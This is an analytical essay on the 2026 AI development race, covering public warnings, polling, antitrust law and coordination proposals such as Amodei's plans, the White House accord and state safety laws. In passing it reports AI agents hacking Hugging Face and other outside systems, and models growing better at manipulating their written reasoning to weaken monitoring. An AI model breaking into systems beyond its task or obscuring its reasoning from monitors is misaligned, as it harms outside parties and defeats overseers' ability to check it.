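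Coxon's story changed as it spread. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and kept the race at the centre of the story. A week later, Martin summed up the warning as a claim that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, which Hubinger then echoed. But Coxon had written that the people building AI believe this could happen, and Hubinger's estimate covered a longer period. More importantly, the summary left out the competition between the two companies, which was Coxon's reason for leaving. Martin discussed competition elsewhere in the interview, and one example can't show how the press as a whole handled the story, but it does show how easily the cause is lost when someone shortens a warning to its most frightening sentence.

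### Hype, or an attempt to shape the rules

Many people suspect that such warnings serve the companies. One suspicion is that the warnings are hype, and that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful enough to be worth investing in. Another is that they are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company tries to shape the rules meant to restrain it so that they hurt its competitors more. These two claims need different evidence.

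Coxon answered the charge of hype by telling Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI as well. Hubinger still works at Anthropic and so has more to gain, but his reply would be odd as advertising. A company that wanted to impress investors would exaggerate its product's power and assure them that it knew how to control it, whereas Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not.

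The market reaction also doesn't fit well with the theory that the warnings were hype meant to raise valuations. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay its share sale. We can't establish anyone's motives from one week of prices, and a company may misjudge how investors will react.

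Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because a company can accept a loss now for a protected position later. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article EconoTimes reprinted from The Conversation, lists several ways the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown. It could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies could also earn back some of their spending, and they would have an excuse if their models had stopped improving.

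The last of these is the weakest. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI revealed that same month that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the company hardly needed an excuse for a lack of progress. The point about smaller competitors is much stronger. A rule that costs every company $50 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.25% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 25% from one that earns $200 million. Even a good safety rule can have this effect. Anthropic's policy asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is the right approach, at least on paper.

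Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made a different accusation. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. On his account, the companies ask for restraint but fight the laws that would impose it, whereas the claim of regulatory capture is that they want laws and write them to suit themselves. Both could be true of the same company on different bills. Comparing what a company says about AI risk with what its lobbyists ask for on each bill would show this, and would be more useful than guessing how sincere its researchers are. A self-serving warning may still be correct, so a motive is a reason to check the claim against other evidence.

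### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI before the September warnings, which seem to have changed their overall view less than the number of people who saw them might suggest. Three pollsters asked about the speed of AI in 2026: Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026); YouGov (2026); and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, whose results appear in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

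| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May – 1 June | majority in every party | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

YouGov had also found 71 percent saying "too fast" in early May. These figures can't establish a trend, because the questions differed. In Pew's February poll, 16 percent said they were not sure. Without them, the share saying "too quickly" would be 75 percent, higher than AP-NORC's figure after the warnings. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults by phone and online, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

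It is more useful to compare answers to the same question. Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In March, 55 percent expected more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 percent did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern in a poll of 18 to 21 September. Both results may be right, because people can become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their minds about daily life.

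In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys about AI for Our World in Data, a research website. Wording also affects these results, because many people choose a middle answer if the pollster offers one. In a recent Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so this result doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing.

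A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but this does not mean they were worried about competition between developers. When asked which danger concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll did not offer well-meaning companies rushing to develop AI as an answer, so someone worried mainly about them would have had to pick one of the other two or give no opinion.

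The AP-NORC poll presented competition as a possible aim of government policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People could rate all of these aims highly, so the poll doesn't measure how much of a lead over China they would give up for more control.

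Other answers suggest that the public would accept remedies aimed at organisations. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People seem to want a rule that applies to everyone even if they haven't heard of collective action problems.

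Support in a poll can still mean little in politics. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. While 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 percent of voters did both, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The title's "don't care" is a harsh reading, because voters may think that politicians can do nothing about AI, or rank prices first because they have to pay them this month. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

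### Whether one story crowds out another

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from harms that AI causes now, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

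The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. People worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and registered their plans in advance, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of polls from different months. It counts clearly against the simple version of the distraction argument.

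People can say in a survey that they worry about everything at once, though, while newspapers and legislatures have room for only a few issues. A story could therefore push another off the agenda without changing people's concerns. Jain's poll shows how different the answers look when people have to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines people had just read, and those reactions may fade.

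The experiments also did not compare stories about a villain, a rebel machine and an organisation under pressure. A suitable experiment would describe the July attack in three versions, with the same length and the same damage in each. The first would emphasise what an attacker could do with such agents, the second the agents' own behaviour, and the third the decision to restart the tests. Participants would then divide a fixed sum between policing misuse, alignment research and enforcing common rules on developers. If the third version led participants to give more to enforcing common rules, that would support what critics of the villain story believe about framing.

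Research on other subjects makes such an effect plausible. In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers of television reports about a particular poor person were more likely to hold the poor responsible for poverty than viewers of reports about general conditions. Stories about a villain or a rogue machine resemble the reports about individuals. But people might react differently to AI, which is less familiar than poverty.

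Attention clearly shifted in September, at least among executives, journalists and officials. Martin gives three reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, more tangible signs of misuse, and the accumulation of warnings and personal experience with AI. These came so close together that nobody can separate the effect of the events from the effect of how people described them. Politics may also have mattered. In YouGov's poll of late May, Republicans were only 5 points less likely than Democrats to say that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's later poll, taken after President Trump had rejected a slowdown, the gap was 22 points (54 percent against 76). That fits the idea that his account of a race persuaded some of his supporters, but the two polls used different questions and samples.

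The evidence that stories about the risk affect where resources go is weaker still. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff to safety work in 2026. But OpenAI did so after an attack by its own agents, which would have been a good reason however the risk was described, and Anthropic did so after months of incidents, warnings and public pressure whose effects nobody can separate. Better evidence would be a budget that changed after a widely read warning without a new incident, or donors who gave to different projects after receiving the same facts framed differently.

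## Attempts to slow down together

If developers hurry because of each other, a rule that binds all of them should slow them down even though none will stop alone, and companies that would rather go slower should welcome it. In 2026 researchers, executives and governments made six notable attempts at joint restraint. None has put a binding limit on speed into force, so they are better evidence of whether companies want a common rule than of whether one would work.

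### What a common rule needs

A shared rule needs a limit that outsiders can measure, such as a cap on the share of its computing power that a company puts into capability research, or a minimum wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Outsiders can't measure whether a company is keeping a promise to develop AI responsibly.

Somebody also has to check that companies comply. The auditing method from Dean and Larsen, described earlier, might misjudge about 6 percent of a company's computing power. In Gan's model, the best rule that delays the companies by at most a year lets them use 7.7 percent of their computing power for capability research. A company that hid another 6 percent would be using 13.7 percent. Because progress in the model depends on the square root of research computing power, that company would advance about a third faster than its honest rivals.

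The rule has to cover every company close enough to take the lead. It could exempt a small developer that is years behind, but not one that would overtake the others six months after they slowed down.

Finally, the penalty has to outweigh what a company could gain by cheating. Suppose the three companies in Gan's model are all following the common rule, and one secretly breaks it to gain a month. Its earlier income and better chance of winning the prize raise its expected payoff by 2.75 percent, while the added danger lowers it by less than 0.1 percent. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, each month gained by cheating would be worth about $37 billion. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to be about $75 billion. Gan's inputs are illustrative,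 but ordinary fines are clearly far too small. A regulator might do better to threaten a company's right to sell its models, as California did with Cruise's permits.

### Calls for restraint, July to September

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted society to have the option of slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. They argued that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

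Senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That is useful in a stag hunt, where each company holds back only if it is fairly confident that the others will too. But employees can't commit their employers, and the statement proposed no limit. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned in a comment that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

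Fist, Khan and colleagues responded more sceptically in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They agreed that there was evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found other parts of the case less clear. They proposed policies meant to be worth adopting even if governments never decide to slow AI down.

OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars. He wanted frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to be widely required for continued development, and wrote that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

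Under a safety bar, a company may go as fast as it likes provided it can show that its models are safe enough. Unlike a fixed speed limit, this would reward companies for making safety research faster. But somebody has to be able to tell whether a model meets the bar. Pachocki himself reported that OpenAI's main method of checking, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning. If the tests are poor, applying the bar strictly would slow developers down, and applying it loosely could let through models with faults that nobody knew how to find.

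Pachocki also argued for speed on the grounds that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this reasoning circular and thought OpenAI had not entirely resolved the problem. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also said that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

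Amodei published a three-step plan the following weekend. Amodei proposed that:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

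The evaluators are meant to let outsiders check the other steps. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its commitments, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell whether an earlier version has already been helping to train the next one. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

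According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among those calling for a slowdown. This is roughly what one would expect if competition were driving the speed, because each company was asking for restraint that also applied to the others. But agreeing with an essay committed them to little, since none of them had yet accepted a numerical limit or an inspector with the power to enforce one.

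### The antitrust obstacle

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own and say publicly that others should do the same. It restricts agreements between competitors, and courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. The subscribers may therefore lose, but their suit shows the legal risk companies would take if they actually agreed to slow down. Such an agreement would make customers wait longer for better products, much as an agreement to produce fewer cars would make them wait longer for a car.

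Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because companies can probably share a method for detecting misaligned models with much less legal risk than they can agree not to train stronger models before a certain date. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" review, in which officials weigh the benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning the arrangement automatically. That would help most with common safety standards, but it is less clear how such a review would treat an agreement on the pace of development.

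Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to discuss prices or shut out newcomers. But guidance may not protect companies from a private lawsuit like the subscribers'. If Congress set the limit, companies would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

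### Are companies free to slow down alone?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that companies are free to slow down on their own. That is a good answer to any company that uses its rivals as an excuse for doing nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 without a waiver or a new law. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the morning it announced its delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

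Sacks's reply is much less convincing as an answer to the collective action problem. In Gan's model of three companies, one company acting alone that cuts its research to the level set by the best common rule achieves only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The company also falls behind and then has less influence over what the others do.

Some people suspect that the leading companies want a common rule to protect their lead. Amodei gives them some support by writing that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed to half speed, a rival three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's present position. So a uniform slowdown can help the leader commercially even when it makes everyone safer.

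A rule can be designed to reduce this advantage. A limit on using new models to improve their successors would most hold back the company with the best models, since the others have less to gain from theirs. A leading company that supported such a limit would be easier to believe than one that asked for expensive paperwork from everybody.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

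1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
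4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. But accounting rules define correct accounts, while the accord sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed while the company kept racing with controls that were too weak.

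The board committee could still be useful. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee that received such warnings directly could have asked why nobody had acted. The committee would help less if its members cared as much about the launch date as the executives did.

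Gan objects that none of the four layers would change what a company gains by going faster, even if Congress made them all compulsory. Each company would still decide how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Audits can make development less dangerous, but in the model faster racing cancels part of the benefit.

The model may understate what audits can do. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on fixing it before training continued, the accord would slow that company down. But the accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and doesn't set a pace for development. The board would have to choose to delay, knowing that rivals might not do the same.

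Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, though, laws or regulations might make sense later. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may itself raise antitrust concerns.

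### Agreements across borders

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

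The Paris Call therefore covers more governments than the White House accord but leaves out the two countries that matter most in the race. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris. The alerts could still do some good without requiring companies to slow down, because a company that learned quickly of a rival's fault could look for the same fault in its own models.

The United States and China agreed on a narrower measure during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt call could prevent a dangerous response if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were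 responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

A hotline could give officials some practice in sharing sensitive information, which they would need for any later agreement, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either inspect the other's companies. Verifying an agreement would be much harder, because an inspector who can see how a rival trains its models can also learn to copy them. Bessent's argument that China would not pause is therefore partly about inspection.

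### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had already asked for some of this in a framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that framework would require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A new system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. The authorities could also block risky models.

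The speed limit is the most important addition. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days using the present one, and researchers keep using the present model during the wait.

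| Waiting period | Time to the next model if the new model doubles research speed | Time if it makes research ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The rule slows researchers only a little while AI gives them modest help, but a great deal once AI does most of the work. With a 90-day wait, each new model in this example would take at least 90 days, no matter how good the previous one was. Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow a new model every month.

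An embedded evaluator could check a waiting period more easily than a limit on computing power, because the evaluator would mainly need to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model. A company might still try to avoid the rule by calling a large improvement a minor update, so the law would have to define a new frontier model carefully. A wait does nothing by itself to make a model safer. Its value depends on what the company and its evaluators do in those weeks, and on whether they can extend the wait if they find something alarming.

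| Attempt | Measurable limit on speed | Verification | Coverage | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' statement | None | Asks for tools | Aims to be international | None |
| Pachocki's essay | Safety bars, not yet defined | Auditors, agencies or international bodies | Meant to be widely mandated | Not specified |
| Amodei's three steps | Limits on the rate of progress, no figure | Embedded evaluators | Democracies first, then others | Not specified |
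| White House accord | None | Internal and outside auditors | Six American companies | None |
| Paris Call | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Ten companies and six countries | None |
| Amodei's five principles | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Audits and embedded evaluators | Frontier developers under US law | Depends on the law |

The proposed law comes closest to what a common rule needs, but Congress has not passed it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders support a bill on AI. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto the bill. A slowdown would also be expensive. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI may reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, so a rule that hurt the companies could hurt the whole economy.

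### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. In Gan's model, a company would earn that back almost immediately by developing AI faster.

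A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that its proposals go further than the California and New York laws by adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

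None of the three laws limits how fast companies develop AI. A company can publish a framework, report every incident on time, pass an audit and still train its next model as fast as it likes. The laws are useful for any later limit, though, because they give officials records to compare and make it riskier for a company to mislead them.

Companies' responses to state laws are also better evidence of what they want than their leaders' essays are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A mandatory audit would also apply to OpenAI's large American competitors, so fear of falling behind them is not a good reason to oppose it. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the cost of following different rules in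 each state. It told Axios it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. But if Bores is right, rivalry can't be the only reason companies resist restraint.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, and the companies that signed the White House accord had promised independent audits. California was receiving incident reports under its law, and New York and Illinois were about to follow. These arrangements should help outsiders learn about dangers sooner, and could help verify a limit on the speed of AI development if anyone imposed one.

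No law or agreement limited how soon a company could use a new frontier model to build its successor. The only known restriction was Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applied to no other company and which Anthropic could end at any time. Anthropic had also postponed its next large training run from November to January, and OpenAI had held back one model but released another.
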